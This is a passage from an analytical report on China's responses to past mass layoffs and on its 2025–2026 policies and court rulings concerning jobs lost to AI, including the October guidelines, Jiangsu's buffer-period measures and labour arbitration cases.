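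Over ten or fifteen years, ageing probably matters more than weak demand, because the fall in the number of workers is large and almost certain. Weak demand is likely to matter more in the next few years, because the workforce shrinks by less than 1 percent a year, while a company can cancel its whole graduate intake in a single autumn.

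## Later job losses as tests: 2008, coal and steel, tutoring and factory robots

China has had several more large job losses since the 1990s, and Beijing's responses to them help test the lessons drawn from that decade. Export factories dismissed tens of millions of migrant workers in 2008 and 2009. From 2016 the government closed coal mines and steel plants, and in 2021 it banned most for-profit school tutoring. Factories have also been replacing workers with robots, often with subsidies. The same party was in power each time and its leaders could learn from the previous episode, so these tests are not independent. But the cases differ in who employed the workers and in whether Beijing wanted the jobs cut, and both differences matter for predicting how it would respond to job losses from AI.

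### The export collapse of 2008

China's monthly exports fell from a little over $136 billion in September 2008 to about $90 billion in January 2009, according to *Authoritarian Resilience under Crisis* (Wallace 2013). Most of those who lost their jobs were migrants from the countryside. China Daily's *20m jobless migrant workers return home* (2009) reports an estimate by Chen Xiwen, a senior rural-affairs official, that 20 million rural migrants, or 15.3 percent, had gone home without work. The estimate came from a survey of 150 villages before the Lunar New Year, so it missed anyone who lost a factory job after the holiday.

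Cai, Du and colleagues, in *Weathering a storm*, put the number of jobs lost in the global financial crisis at 20 to 36 million. Huang, Zhi and colleagues (2010), in *The Impact of the Global Financial Crisis on Off-Farm Employment and Earnings*, estimated that 49 million people were out of work at some point between October 2008 and April 2009, half of whom had found new work outside farming by April. Even the lowest figure is not far below the official count of layoffs from state-owned enterprises, which were spread over six years.

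Meng, Kong and Zhang (2010), in *How Much Do We Know about the Impact of the Economic Downturn*, point not only to falling exports but also to the tight economic policy Beijing adopted in 2007 to slow growth, and to the Labour Contract Law, which came into force in January 2008. Beijing may therefore have contributed to the shock, although it had no reason to want one of this size.

The government responded by trying to keep people in work. In November 2008 it adopted a $586 billion stimulus plan, which Cai and colleagues put at over 13 percent of a year's GDP. Banks lent heavily to struggling factories in the cities, and construction projects in the interior gave returning migrants another place to look for work. Officials also made layoffs harder. Six provinces urged factories to avoid large cuts, as China Daily (2008) reported, and firms planning to cut more than a certain number of jobs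 had to apply to the local personnel department first. Ten years earlier, officials had given firms quotas for how many workers to lay off. In February 2009 the State Council issued national guidance that stressed the procedures for mass layoffs, according to the law firm Benesch.

In January 2009, a State Council circular told local officials to make graduate employment their top priority, according to *China Issues New Hukou Policies to Promote Employment*, by the Congressional-Executive Commission on China, a US government body. China Daily's *SOEs to recruit more graduates to ease job pressure* (2009) reported that the 99 SOEs under central control planned to hire 203,000 graduates that year, 7 percent more than in 2008. The increase was about 13,000 jobs, enough for one in 500 of the 6.5 million graduates about to enter the job market.

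Migrants got less help. City unemployment benefits were generally open only to people with a local hukou. In some cities up to 80 percent of migrants lived in factory dormitories, so they could lose their job and their home on the same day. Those who closed their pension accounts recovered their own contributions, about 8 percent of wages, but not their employer's 20 percent. Millions returned to their villages, where some found that local officials had leased their land to others.

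Wallace argues that this dispersal protected the Party, because 20 million jobless people scattered across the countryside are less dangerous than the same people outside closed factories in a few coastal cities. That is plausible, but the stimulus came at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the calm. Huang and colleagues credit the fast recovery. By August 2009, less than 2 percent of the rural labour force was unemployed because of the crisis. Most office workers who lost their jobs to AI would have no family farm to return to, and a stimulus would help them less if firms no longer needed their skills.

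The calm was only relative, as the number of workers in registered collective disputes rose from 271,704 in 2007 to 502,569 in 2008, although new laws had also made it cheaper to file a case. In November 2008, workers at the Kaida toy factory in Dongguan rejected a severance offer and smashed offices and police vehicles. The same month, hundreds of workers fought with police in Shenzhen after a paper factory dismissed them while owing them three months' wages. Police arrested a dozen of the leaders, and the city agreed to pay the wages. Officials in Liaoyang had used the same combination of payments and arrests in 2002.

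Chen Xiwen told local leaders to meet protesters face to face and, in principle, not to send police unless there was violence, according to CECC's *Officials' Early Response to Unemployment and "Social Unrest" During Downturn* (2009).

### A forecast from the same history

Meredith Wen's *Fighting for Harmony*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, used the SOE layoffs to predict what the Party would do in the financial crisis. The article appeared in January 2009, before anyone knew how the crisis would end, so it offers a rare chance to check a forecast based on the same history that people now apply to AI.

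| Forecast | Outcome | How hard it was to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing would halt painful SOE reform | State-sector layoffs almost stopped | Fairly hard, though Beijing had already relaxed its targets for SOEs |
| It would turn to labour-intensive construction | It did | Easy, because the stimulus plan was already public |
| It would be conciliatory while protesters stayed unorganised | Cities often paid back wages, but police arrested some leaders | Moderately hard |
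| Nobody would seriously challenge the regime | Nobody did | Easy, since this is true in most years |

The forecast was right on nearly every point, but it relied on a doubtful account of history. Meredith Wen thought that Beijing had "slammed the brakes on reform" in 1999 because of slow growth and unrest, and expected it to do so again. But according to official figures that Solinger collected, SOEs laid off about as many people in 1999 as in 1998. The main phase of layoffs lasted until 2002. Someone who knew those figures could have used the same episode to predict that Beijing would instead let SOEs keep cutting jobs through the crisis.

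Other evidence also supported the forecast. Schucher (2009), a researcher in Hamburg, described the stimulus that spring as at least a temporary shift towards labour-intensive growth, and thought outsiders often underestimated how adaptable China's leaders were. Beijing also plainly had nothing to gain from losing export jobs, so the forecast's success is only weak evidence that the 1990s are a good guide.

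The article also said little about where the dismissed migrants would go, which Wallace thinks was crucial. It could not have foreseen the worst violence connected with the crisis. In June 2009 Han Chinese workers at a toy factory in Guangdong attacked Uyghur colleagues after a false rumour of rape, and two Uyghurs died. Riots followed in July in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, and killed nearly 200 people. This was ethnic violence rather than a labour protest, but it started in a factory and spread across the country within weeks.

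### Coal and steel from 2016

The 2008 stimulus helped cause the next round of layoffs. *Winners and Losers*, a Peking University paper by Ge, Huang and colleagues (2025), explains that the stimulus poured money into construction and heavy industry, which encouraged coal companies to expand. Demand weakened from 2012, but local governments kept uncompetitive mines open to protect jobs and tax revenue. By 2015, more than 90 percent of coal companies were reportedly losing money.

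In February 2016 the State Council ordered the coal industry to eliminate 500 million tons of annual capacity and restructure another 500 million within three to five years. The total equalled about a quarter of average annual output. The government expected to cut 1.3 million jobs in coal and 500,000 in steel, or about 15 percent of the two workforces (Nie and Cianciolo 2016, *Here's Why China Laying Off 1.8 Million Workers Is Actually Good News*). Reuters reported at the time that cuts across all industries with excess capacity might eventually affect five to six million people.

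The tools were familiar from the 1990s. Companies could move miners to other jobs, pay severance, or retire people within five years of pension age. Local governments could offer training and public posts. Beijing improved on the 1990s response by announcing a fund of 100 billion yuan ($15.3 billion) in the same year as the cuts.

The fund came to $8,500, or about 55,600 yuan, for each of 1.8 million jobs. The central budget for SOE workers laid off from 1998 to 2003 came to 2,600 yuan each, but wages were much lower then. According to the National Bureau of Statistics, average annual pay at urban employers, excluding most private firms, was about 10,400 yuan over those six years and 67,600 yuan in 2016. The coal and steel money was therefore worth nearly ten months' pay per job, and the earlier money about three months' pay per worker.

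By that measure, Beijing had become three times as generous. But coal employment fell from 6.11 million at the end of 2013 to 3.47 million at the end of 2018, twice the planned cut. If everyone who left the coal industry in those years and 500,000 steelworkers had shared the fund equally, each would have got about 32,000 yuan, or less than six months' pay. This estimate is probably too low, because some of those miners left before the fund existed and others retired at the normal age. Even so, it is nearly twice the figure for the 1990s. Coal executives thought even 55,000 yuan per worker was inadequate.

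The best-known protest took place at Longmay, a state-owned company in Heilongjiang and the largest coal producer in the north-east. It had about 248,000 employees in 2014 and planned to cut up to 100,000 jobs. In March 2016 the provincial governor, Lu Hao, told a press conference at the national legislature that all of Longmay's underground miners had been paid. Miners marched in protest, and some said they had received nothing since October. Within about a week Lu admitted that underground workers were owed wages too, and officials told the company to pay.

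Ge and colleagues studied how the coal cuts affected whole cities, using a national survey that followed about 35,000 people between 2012 and 2018. They compared cities where mines had closed or reduced capacity with cities where none had. The cuts had no clear effect on the share of people in work, perhaps because more people took jobs in shops or property. But average annual income fell by 899 yuan, or 5.5 percent, relative to other cities, and people aged 35 to 65 suffered most. Divorce also became more common, and more people thought unemployment was a serious problem.

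Crime rose as well. Ge and colleagues used court judgments to estimate that the cuts led to 3.7 more convicted offenders a month per million residents, an increase of 8.4 percent. Property crimes such as theft and fraud increased, but violent crime did not. Most of the additional offenders acted alone and received short sentences.

The fund was mainly for SOE workers, although about 77 percent of the affected mines were not state-owned. Fieldwork in Inner Mongolia cited in the paper found that workers from non-state mines got almost no help. Ge and colleagues argue that the fund softened the harm in cities where state mines made up a larger share of the closures. The crime figures partly support this. The number of offenders rose by 4.3 per million in cities with more non-state closures. In the other cities it rose by 1.6 per million, an increase too small to distinguish from zero.

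The income figures are less convincing. People lost 951 yuan a year in the cities with more non-state closures and 783 yuan in the others, and chance could easily explain a gap that small. State companies could also move miners to other jobs, so any protection the miners had may not have come from the fund alone.

Someone who knew only the 1990s could have predicted most of this, including the years of delay, the preference for SOE workers and the sudden payment after a protest. These layoffs were also far smaller, and Hurst notes that later cuts in coal and other heavy industry never came close to those of the 1990s in pace or severity.

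### The tutoring ban of 2021

Coal companies were losing money when Beijing shrank their industry, whereas tutoring companies were growing fast. In July 2021 the Party and the State Council ordered firms that taught core school subjects to children of compulsory school age to become non-profit, and barred them from raising money on the stock market. The stated aim was to reduce the pressure on pupils and the cost to their parents.

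Most of the tutoring industry disappeared within months. The Ministry of Education later counted fewer than 5,000 in-person centres for school subjects, down from about 124,000. Yu Minhong, the founder of New Oriental, one of the largest companies, said it dismissed 60,000 people in 2021 and that refunds, severance and cancelled leases cost it close to 20 billion yuan. There is no reliable national count of the jobs lost, but many belonged to young graduates, and the official unemployment rate for 16- to 24-year-olds was already about 16 percent.

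Beijing created no equivalent of the coal fund for these workers, and what they got depended mostly on their employer. New Oriental had large cash reserves, while some weaker firms closed owing money to staff and parents. Unpaid tutors and angry parents protested outside some of these firms, but no movement spread from city to city as the workers' marches had in 2002.

The layoffs of the 1990s would have been a poor guide to the 2021 decision on private tutoring. They came after years of losses and delay, and leaders treated the workers as people the state owed something. In 2021, leaders closed down a healthy private industry with little warning, which is evidence against the view that Beijing accepts job losses only as a last resort.

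The leaders may have underestimated the losses, or they may have seen the cost of raising children as a threat to the country's future, since births were falling. But the tutoring ban does not fit the tolerance hypothesis neatly, because it was not an ordinary gain in efficiency or growth. It is best described as a decision to give up private-sector jobs for a social goal the leaders considered important.

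### Factory robots since 2014

Industrial robots are the closest precedent for AI, because Beijing subsidised a technology that could replace workers. In 2014, Xi Jinping called for a robot revolution in manufacturing. The five-year plan for 2016 to 2020 allocated billions of yuan to help manufacturers modernise, and Guangdong province promised to spend $150 billion on robots and automation centres. *How Do Workers Adjust to Robots?* (Giuntella, Lu and Wang, 2024), the source of these figures, also cites reports that the electronics manufacturer Foxconn replaced more than 400,000 jobs with robots between 2012 and 2016.

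To find out what happened to workers, the researchers estimated each city's exposure to robots from its mix of industries in 2000 and the number of robots each industry later installed across China. They then followed the same people from 2010 to 2016. Because a city could lose jobs for reasons unrelated to robots, they also used the spread of robots in nine European countries to isolate the part of the change that came from better technology.

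An increase of one standard deviation in exposure, roughly the typical gap between a city and the average, lowered a person's chance of having a job by 5 percentage points and cut hourly pay by 8 percent. People who kept working worked 8 percent longer hours, so their annual earnings showed no clear fall. The harm was greatest for men, people with less education, and prime-age and older workers. Younger workers were more likely to take training courses, while older ones were more likely to retire early, as many SOE workers had.

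An earlier version of the paper, *How do Workers and Households Adjust to Robots?* (2022), found that affected households kept up their spending by borrowing about 10 percent more. They also spent 24 percent more on their children's after-school classes and activities. Some of that money presumably went to the tutoring companies that Beijing later shut down.

An article on the economics site VoxDev reports that robots also reduced workplace injuries, most of all among older and less educated employees. These groups were among those that lost the most work.

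Few workers seem to have protested against the robots themselves, perhaps partly because migrants, who do much of China's factory work, had other options. *Little to Lose*, based on surveys of more than 2,400 workers and 600 companies, found that migrants worried less about automation than local workers did. Migrants who lost a factory job could move to another city or go home and be no worse off, while local workers were more pessimistic about finding an equally good job. This suggests that programmers and clerks with a mortgage and a local hukou would be more anxious about AI than migrants were about robots.

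Robots also replace people gradually. A factory can install a few machines at a time and leave jobs unfilled when workers quit or retire, so hundreds of people may never lose their jobs at once. The SOE layoffs would not have prepared anyone for such gradual job losses.

### Who got help, and when Beijing chose the losses

| Episode | Beijing's attitude to the losses | Main employers | Main help for workers |
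|---|---|---|---|
| SOE layoffs | Ordered many of them | State | Allowances, insurance and early pensions |
| Export collapse, 2008–2009 | Tried to prevent them | Private and foreign firms | Construction jobs, and back pay after protests |
| Coal and steel, from 2016 | Planned them | State and private firms | A national fund, mainly for SOE workers |
| Tutoring, 2021 | Accepted them | Private firms | Severance, where the firm could pay |
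| Factory robots, from about 2014 | Subsidised the technology | Mostly private firms | Training and early retirement |

State workers did best in these cases, while employees of private firms usually had to rely on their employer. The main exception was the migrants of 2008. When owners fled without paying wages, local governments often paid the workers because they feared more protests. Help therefore went to people who could cause trouble as well as to people with a claim on the state. Tutors had a weaker claim and were less able to cause trouble, since most worked in small centres for private companies.

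A rule for when Beijing chooses to destroy jobs is harder to find. Beijing waited years before cutting SOEs and coal mines, even though both were losing money, which fits the last-resort hypothesis. Its rescue of export jobs in 2008 is weaker evidence about its willingness to accept job losses, because letting those factories close would not have benefited it. The robot subsidies are better evidence that it tolerates job losses, since they offered only an ordinary gain in efficiency. But the working-age population had begun to shrink and wages were rising, so officials could reasonably have expected robots to fill a shortage of workers.

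AI adoption is a political goal for China's leaders, as the tutoring ban was, and it promises growth, as factory robots did. These precedents suggest that Beijing would let private firms replace workers gradually, with little compensation, as long as the losses remained scattered. If large employers dismissed hundreds of thousands of people within a few months, Beijing would probably respond more as it did in 2008, by limiting layoffs and quickly paying protesters. It might also introduce a stimulus, although more spending would not bring back jobs that AI could do more cheaply.

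## What Beijing has written about AI and jobs, 2025 to 2026

In 1997 the Party openly called for state firms to cut jobs. Beijing does not call for job cuts in its AI documents from 2025 and 2026. It tells officials to spread the technology quickly without putting large numbers of people out of work, but it has set dates and numbers only for spreading the technology.

### From AI Plus to the June employment plan

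The State Council sent *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), known as AI Plus, to every provincial government and central ministry in August 2025. Its targets, 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, are penetration rates for smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for their users), though people usually describe them as shares of key sectors that will adopt AI. A city could presumably raise such a rate by giving every clerk an AI assistant without replacing any of them, so the targets are weaker evidence than they seem that Beijing wants firms to cut staff.

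A short passage in AI Plus also directs officials to assess the employment risks of AI applications, steer innovation towards areas that create more jobs, and reduce the impact on employment. Hunan province repeated these points in its own AI Plus plan that October, according to Geopolitechs' *China will release policy document on responding to the impact of AI*.

The AI Safety and Governance Framework 2.0, a non-binding catalogue of risks from September 2025, warned of "a significant decline in demand for traditional labor". The first version, a year earlier, had mentioned only changing "views on employment". Sheehan, who quotes both, also describes a national standard that a technical committee finalised a couple of months after AI Plus. It includes general guidance on assessing how generative AI affects jobs, but firms do not have to follow it.

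The rules on job assessments may tighten, because Chinese regulators often start with a vague rule and make it stricter over several years. Sheehan's example is the duty to label AI-generated content, which appeared in 2021, was hardly enforced, and became precise only in autumn 2025. If the rules on job assessments developed at the same speed, firms would face detailed requirements in about 2029.

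The Party's Central Committee called for better assessment and early warning of job losses in October 2025. A month later Gong Piming, a researcher at a think tank under the main planning agency, admitted in the Party newspaper Study Times that China's assessment and warning systems were not yet well established. Gong also wanted officials to calibrate the level of automation in manufacturing, and to balance innovation against "social tolerance". In 1999 Jiang Zemin had used almost the same phrase about the reform of state-owned enterprises.

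In January 2026 the labour ministry promised a document devoted to AI and employment. The Fifteenth Five-Year Plan, which sets national priorities for 2026 to 2030, followed in March with a brief instruction to "comprehensively address" the effect of new technologies such as AI on jobs.

The State Council's employment plan for the same five years came out in June. The *Employment-First Strategy Plan for 2026–2030* (2026) sets a "bottom line" that large-scale unemployment must not occur. Officials must be careful about policies that would clearly shrink employment. They must also consider jobs when choosing investment projects, and adjust projects already under way if monitoring shows a problem. Local governments that can afford it may set up a reserve fund for employment risks.

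Unlike the last one, the new five-year plan has no target for new urban jobs, as The Next Web's *China's new five-year plan makes tracking AI's hit to jobs* points out. Perhaps AI made the number too hard to predict, or a shrinking workforce made it less useful. According to The Next Web, the plan mostly "explores" and "researches". That is a little unfair, because officials are also supposed to improve a system for detecting and handling job losses from AI, though they have no deadline.

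### The October guidelines

The promised document appeared on 23 October, nine months after the ministry's announcement. The General Office of the State Council (2026), which outranks the labour ministry, sent it to provincial governments and central agencies. It is an instruction to officials, not a law, so a worker can't sue a company for ignoring it.

The guidelines set 18 tasks in six areas. The areas are job creation through AI (four tasks), employment-friendly ways of adopting AI (three), skills (two), employment services (three), workers' rights and social insurance (three), and monitoring and emergencies (three). Only the sixth and seventh tasks could do much to slow deployment. Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026) summarises the guidelines in English.

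Under the sixth, officials should promote AI first in jobs that are dangerous or hard to fill. In labour-intensive industries, they should minimise harm to workers and carefully manage AI's "scope, pace, and intensity", in the translation by Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026).

The guidelines do not define a labour-intensive industry. The June plan uses the term mainly for businesses such as textiles, light manufacturing and construction. Customer-service centres might count too, but software and accounting firms probably would not. Yet Gong lists software engineers and junior accountants among the first people AI will affect. Yuan (2026) likewise argues in *Two "Additions" for Stable Jobs in the AI Era*, a Science and Technology Daily article, that the workers most immediately at risk are office staff in routine jobs, where many graduates start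 their careers. The guidelines offer these workers mostly courses and careers advice.

The seventh task is risk assessment. If an AI project is in a field that firms need official permission to enter, and it could cause a large loss of jobs, officials must assess that risk when they review the project and arrange help for the workers. In other fields they should assess the risk "in light of actual conditions", which leaves the decision to them. Beijing News's *What Policy Support Can Workers in Transition Get?* (2026) points out that the General Office gave no list of industries and no threshold for a large loss. A new robotaxi service would presumably need an assessment, but a company that buys software to do its office work probably would not, because it needs no permit.

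The sixth task also encourages firms to explore an "unemployment buffer period", in which a firm that adopts AI on a large scale would warn affected workers in advance and help them move to other work. The phrase had never appeared in a national policy document before, according to Economic Daily's *How to Balance Innovation and Employment in the AI Era* (2026). The guidelines do not specify how long the period should last or what workers should earn during it.

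Beijing News gives an example of how little a buffer period might offer workers. A woman in Guangdong, whom it calls Ms Guo, checked AI-translated subtitles for a company selling short dramas abroad. After the company gave the checking to AI as well, Guo negotiated one more month of work while she looked for another job. Chinese law already requires 30 days' notice, or a month's pay instead, for several kinds of dismissal. A buffer period would have to be longer, or include real training and job offers, to give workers much more than the law already does.

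### Money and emergencies

The guidelines contain no budget for displaced workers. They do mention money for businesses, including state investment funds for AI companies and a special loan scheme for firms that keep or add jobs. Under the guidelines, eligible workers who lose their jobs to AI should receive advice, training, job offers and help with starting a business. Those with unemployment insurance should get their benefits promptly and in full.

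One task covers income distribution, but most of it concerns pay for AI specialists and other highly skilled people, who need help least. Another mentions using the gains from AI to improve people's livelihoods, without explaining how anyone would collect or share them.

The last of the 18 tasks adds AI to the risks covered by the government's existing arrangements for preventing mass unemployment and requires officials to prepare emergency plans. This approach is consistent with Beijing's quick response to the export collapse of 2008. Such plans may offer little help when people lose their jobs a few at a time.

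Beijing was still pushing for faster adoption. On 21 October, two days before the guidelines came out, the general offices of the Party and the State Council called for AI Plus to reach every industry, according to a headline in National Business Daily's *General Office: Reduce Job Replacement by AI* (2026). The first of the 18 tasks repeats the order to carry out AI Plus in depth.

Chinese commentators have tried to reconcile the two aims. Yuan argues that the guidelines are meant to let workers respond earlier, not to slow the technology down. Shen Wei, a language researcher, argues similarly in China Youth Daily's *Cushioning the Shock of AI Replacement* (2026) that officials are choosing the order and timing of adoption so that the losses do not all come at once. The economist Zhang Jie said in Beijing Daily's *Preventing a Huge Short-Term Shock to the Labour Market* (2026) that the risk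 would be manageable if change came gradually enough for people to switch industries. Sheehan, writing before the guidelines, guessed that the authorities saw obstacles to dismissing workers as a way to gain time.

Buying time makes sense if new jobs appear later, or if enough older workers retire. It helps much less if AI learns the new jobs as quickly as people do.

### What officials have done with the instructions

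Jiangsu, a rich industrial province north of Shanghai, acted before the General Office did. In September 2026 its government told officials to explore a buffer period and a minimum rate of human participation in labour-intensive industries. If that rate were 30 percent, people would have to do at least 30 percent of the work in a factory or warehouse. Jiangsu has not announced a figure. A minimum rate would limit AI deployment much more than anything in the national guidelines, but firms could easily evade it by keeping people in jobs with little to do.

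Huang (2026), in *Jiangsu's "Gift Package" for High-Quality Employment*, reports that under the same measures Jiangsu plans three million subsidised training places from 2026 to 2030, a million of them in AI, and 200,000 government-supported posts for graduates each year. Jiangsu also wants to monitor the job market using data on industrial electricity use and wage payments. Bloomberg had reported in June that the central authorities planned to use such data.

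The Jiangsu government published a follow-up, the *Plan for High-Quality and Full Employment* (2026), on 5 December. It makes employment part of the province's social stability risk assessments, in which officials judge whether a policy or project might cause unrest. It also calls for a better system for responding to large layoffs. Unrest can damage officials' careers, so those who give little attention to employment targets may give more to anything connected with stability.

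Beijing does not seem to have issued national rules on assessments and buffer periods by early December. Six weeks is a short time for a Chinese ministry to issue rules, so their absence is weak evidence that Beijing has lost interest.

Assessing job losses in advance also predates AI Plus. The State Council (2015) ordered officials to evaluate how economic policy affected employment, and to favour projects that created more and better jobs. In 2024 the Party and the State Council extended these evaluations to the risk of unemployment from major policies and projects. The 2015 order did not prevent the coal and steel cuts of 2016 or the tutoring ban of 2021.

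Assessments can delay local projects. Tiantai, a county in Zhejiang province, had reviewed 13 major projects by the end of November 2025. Developers assessed their own projects first, then the labour bureau checked the assessments, sometimes with outside experts. Officials postponed one project, a platform for managing electricity supplies, partly because it would create too few jobs in the county. It is harder to predict what local officials would do with a project that promised investment and tax revenue but would replace 500 workers.

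### The tools of the 1990s and the tools of 2026

Much of the help on offer would be familiar to a worker laid off in 1998.

| Tool | SOE layoffs | AI, 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training | One free course for each worker in a re-employment centre | Subsidised AI courses, a million places in Jiangsu by 2030 |
| Job placement | One consultation and details of three vacancies | Advice and job offers for eligible workers |
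| Unemployment insurance | Up to two years, after at least a year of premiums | The same minimum of one year's premiums |
| Transitional status | Up to three years in a centre, with an allowance | Voluntary buffer period, with no set length or pay |
| Rewards for employers | Tax relief for hiring laid-off workers | Refunds for avoiding layoffs, subsidies for hiring young people |
| Early retirement | Very common | Not in the guidelines |
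| Advance assessment | Forecasts of total job losses | Required for some projects that need official approval |
| Pace of job losses | Quotas for cutting staff | Caution in labour-intensive industries |
| Central money for displaced workers | 73.1 billion yuan, 1998–2003 | No new fund in the guidelines |
| Income support | Dibao, the new minimum income for poor households | No new transfer in the guidelines |

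The buffer period is the closest equivalent to xiagang status, since both let workers keep a tie to their employer while they look for something else. But xiagang workers were owed an allowance and could at least complain if it never came, while workers have no claim to a buffer period if their firm decides not to offer one.

Since 2015, China's unemployment insurance fund has paid money back to firms that lay off few or no workers. Under rules renewed in 2026, large firms can recover up to 30 percent of the previous year's premiums and smaller ones up to 60 percent, according to Xinhua's *Helping Firms Keep and Add Jobs* (2026). This is an improvement on the 1990s, when the state mostly paid to support workers after they had lost their jobs.

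The refunds are small, however. Even at the premium rates of 2004, when firms and workers together paid 3 percent of wages, a large firm could recover at most 0.9 percent of its wage bill. A refund of that size would hardly deter a company that could replace one worker in ten. A company that stops recruiting can still collect the refund, because it has not laid anyone off. The same rules offer a one-off payment of up to 1,500 yuan to firms that hire a recent graduate or a registered unemployed person aged 16 to 24. That is unlikely to persuade a firm to hire someone whose work AI can do.

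The instruction to go slowly in labour-intensive industries is the biggest departure from the quotas of the 1990s. Slower automation in clothing factories would probably do China little harm in a technological race with the United States, so Beijing seems willing to give up some efficiency to protect jobs where the strategic harm is small. This supports the last-resort hypothesis only modestly, because nobody has yet said what will happen to officials who ignore the instruction.

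### The argument over welfare

The most obvious omission is large income transfers, which Xi Jinping has opposed for years. In a 2021 speech he criticised Latin American countries whose generous welfare systems had, in his view, created "a group of lazy people with unearned incomes". The next year, in the Party journal Seeking Truth, he warned China to avoid "the idleness-breeding trap of welfarism".

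Sheehan distinguishes two parts of this objection. One is the practical concern that governments may promise more than they can afford and then disappoint people. The other is a belief that handouts make people idle, and this belief would remain even if AI made China much richer. State media seem to be writing with the objection in mind. A People's Daily commentary in March 2026 described education and lifelong learning as a safety net for workers but did not propose giving them money.

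The best-known economist on the other side is Cai Fang, who helped estimate that state firms laid off 34 million workers. In *Guiding AI to Create More and Better Jobs*, Cai Fang (2025) argued mainly for steering the technology. Cai wrote that new jobs might be fewer than the old ones and arrive later, but that the balance would depend on what developers and firms used AI for. Firms could raise productivity in ways other than cutting labour, Cai argued, and law and policy could give innovators other goals.

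By February 2026 Cai had gone further, arguing that AI would match or exceed human intelligence before very long and would increasingly replace all human jobs. Cai therefore wanted Beijing to spend more on welfare and explore a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. Cai also called for subsidies for "Baumol jobs", named after the economist William Baumol, in which productivity barely rises. The performing arts are an example, since a string quartet still needs four players. Cai suggested that bookshops and other businesses with "nostalgic value" could get support too.

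Scanlon takes the appearance of such ideas in mainstream debate as a sign that Chinese officials see AI displacement as a structural problem. But an economist's proposals are poor evidence of what officials believe, and the October guidelines suggest that officials accepted only the cheaper ones. The General Office adopted the idea of steering innovation towards jobs and wants services to employ more people, but it left out the basic income and the subsidies for Baumol jobs.

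Other proposals offer more than training but less than a basic income. Liu Qingfeng, the founder of the AI company iFlytek and a member of China's legislature, has called for a special unemployment insurance scheme for people who lose their jobs to AI. Liu Enzhi, of Tsinghua University's School of Marxism, wants displaced workers to have a stable income while they look for new work.

Cost is a good argument against a basic income but a much weaker one against targeted payments. Giving each of China's 1.4 billion people 500 yuan a month would cost 8.4 trillion yuan a year, nearly two-fifths of the roughly 22 trillion yuan the government collected in 2024. Layoffs on the scale of the government's 1998–2003 count would affect about 52 million people today. Paying all of them 2,000 yuan a month for a year would cost about 1.25 trillion yuan, less than 6 percent of revenue. Beijing could find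 that much in an emergency, so its reluctance to promise anything similar is probably due more to Xi's views, or to a belief that the losses will be small, than to a lack of money.

Xi might change his mind. If AI caused hardship like that of the 1990s, the Party could present new payments as insurance or as a share in the country's technological progress, while still condemning welfarism.

### What official texts can prove

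A government would order training, research and monitoring whether it was very worried about jobs or mainly worried about bad publicity. Sheehan thinks the Party is increasingly anxious about people's fear of AI as well as about AI itself, and a document with 18 reassuring tasks is an easy way to calm them. These parts of the guidelines are therefore very weak evidence of how many job losses the leaders would accept.

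In 2024, official guidelines described a general need to "proactively respond" to new technologies (quoted in Zhou, 2024, *Steps taken for evolving job market*). By 2026, officials were giving specific instructions about which jobs AI should enter first. That change is hard to explain unless senior officials had become more concerned. The texts don't show whether they fear poverty, protest or weak consumer spending, and different officials may well fear different things.

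Official promises are not a reliable guide to what people will receive. In the 1990s, laid-off workers often did not get the allowances they were promised, while there were quotas for job cuts. In 2026 the numerical targets are for AI adoption, and an official with limited time and money might reasonably conclude that adoption matters more than keeping promises to workers.

Central documents often leave the details to provinces and later rules, so vague wording does not prove that Beijing is insincere. But costly commitments would be much better evidence of its priorities. For example, a central fund for displaced workers would use money that could go to AI companies, and a compulsory buffer period would make it more expensive for firms to replace people.

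## Court rulings, robotaxi limits and quiet layoffs: what officials and firms have done

Companies that replace workers with AI already face one real constraint, which comes from the older Labour Contract Law rather than from Beijing's AI documents. To end a contract, an employer generally needs the worker's agreement or specific grounds such as misconduct or incompetence, and finding a cheaper way to do the work does not qualify. Between December 2025 and November 2026, labour officials and courts in four cities published four disputes over jobs lost to AI or other automated systems, all of which the worker won.

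### The legal test

The central issue in the disputes was Article 40(3) of the law, which allows dismissal after a "major change in objective circumstances". The change must have made the contract impossible to carry out, and the employer must have tried and failed to agree new terms with the worker. The employer must also give the usual 30 days' notice or a month's pay instead.

Arbitrators in a Beijing case found that choosing to adopt AI does not count as a major change, Beijing Daily reported. They followed local guidance that defines a major change as one that the two sides could not have foreseen when they signed the contract and that makes the contract impossible, or unfairly expensive, to continue. The examples are natural disasters and new laws or policies that force a company to move, stop production or make something else. The company in this case had adopted AI to stay competitive,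 so the arbitrators treated the change as a normal business risk that it could not pass on to an employee.

This reasoning is more convincing about the firm's choice to adopt AI than about its ability to foresee the change. The worker, Liu, joined in 2009 to collect map data by hand, and hardly anyone then would have predicted that AI would take over the job by 2024. Yin Feiyang, a doctoral researcher in law quoted by China Youth Daily, thinks the present rules fit AI poorly and wants them to explicitly require firms to find displaced workers other work.

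The courts have left open the possibility that AI could justify a dismissal. Chen Shiyuan, a judge in a Guangzhou case, said there was no general answer. According to China National Radio's *A Judge Explains Why the Dismissal Was Illegal* (2026), Chen said a court must ask whether AI's takeover of a particular job in a particular industry had become irresistible, unforeseeable and beyond the firm's reasonable control. A translation agency whose customers had all switched to free software might therefore have a better case than one that chose to switch to it. So might a struggling company. The Hangzhou court pointed out that the employer before it had not cited downsizing or operating difficulties, according to OPB's *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI* (2026).

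Employers have also failed to prove that the contract was impossible to continue. The Guangzhou company abolished its graphic designer Wei's post, but it still had "full-project" designers, and Wei said he would have accepted such a job. In Yantai, Shandong province, a company said it no longer needed its cashier, Kang, because its finance system had become more automated. The court noted that other finance staff were still working as normal, according to the Yantai news site Shuimu's *Worker Dismissed on the Pretext of Replacement by an Intelligent System* (2026).

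The employers in these cases also negotiated poorly. Before talks began, Kang's employer decided that Kang was unsuitable for any vacancy, and it then said it would not pursue a transfer. Even the company's trade union objected to the dismissal. Wei's employer discussed only how much it would pay him to leave. In Hangzhou, a company offered its quality-assurance supervisor, Zhou, another job at 15,000 yuan a month instead of 25,000, and the courts ruled that a job with a 40 percent pay cut was not a reasonable offer.

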